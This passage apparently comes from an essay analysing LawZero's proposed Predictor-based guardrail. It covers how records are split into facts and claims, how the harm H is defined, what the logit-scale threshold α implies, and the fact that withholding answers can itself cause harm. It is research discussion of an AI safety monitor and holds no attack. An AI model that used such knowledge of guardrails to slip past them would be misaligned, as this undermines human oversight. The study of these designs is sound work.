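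Preparing the records also involves choices. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims. Whoever designs the contextualisation program has to decide which statements count as facts and which as claims, and a mistake matters because the Predictor takes factual records as true. Even accurate records can be one-sided. The insurance claims in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues recorded what patients cost much better than how ill they were, and contextualising them wouldn't supply the missing information.

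Moral claims are harder, because people disagree about whether they can be true at all. The team therefore records who made each claim. Everyone can agree that a particular person said torture is wrong, whatever they think about moral truth. The team doesn't promise that the Predictor will find the moral truth, if there is one.

This works for the data, but the guardrail has to predict directly whether H will happen, and deciding what counts as "harm" requires a judgement. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests treating an ambiguous rule as a range of possible interpretations, each with its own probability. A cautious guardrail can then withhold an answer that is dangerous under even one plausible interpretation, though somebody still has to write the rule.

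The team calls the choice of H a human decision and says that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one that good, because the Predictor doesn't act to prevent H. A poor definition makes the scaffold release some bad answers and withhold some good ones, but it doesn't give a powerful agent the wrong goal. This supports part of claim B, since specifying values for a filter is much easier than specifying everything an agent should pursue.

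The threshold α contains a judgement, because it treats equal increases in risk on the logit scale as equally serious. A rise from one in a million to three in a million is an increase of 1.1 on that scale, and so is a rise from 20% to 43%. A guardrail with α at 0.5 withholds both answers, though somebody who cared about the expected number of injuries would find the second rise far worse. The team also assumes that giving no answer is safe, and says that cases where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis. For example, someone who asks about chest pain may be worse off with "noprediction" than with a risky answer.

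LawZero acknowledges that its method doesn't produce "a saint", because the Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle. Bengio thinks society should decide the guardrail's red lines, preferably democratically. People could read the definition of H and the value of α and argue for different ones. They couldn't read all the records, so somebody would have to train another Predictor on a different set to find out how much the choice of records matters.
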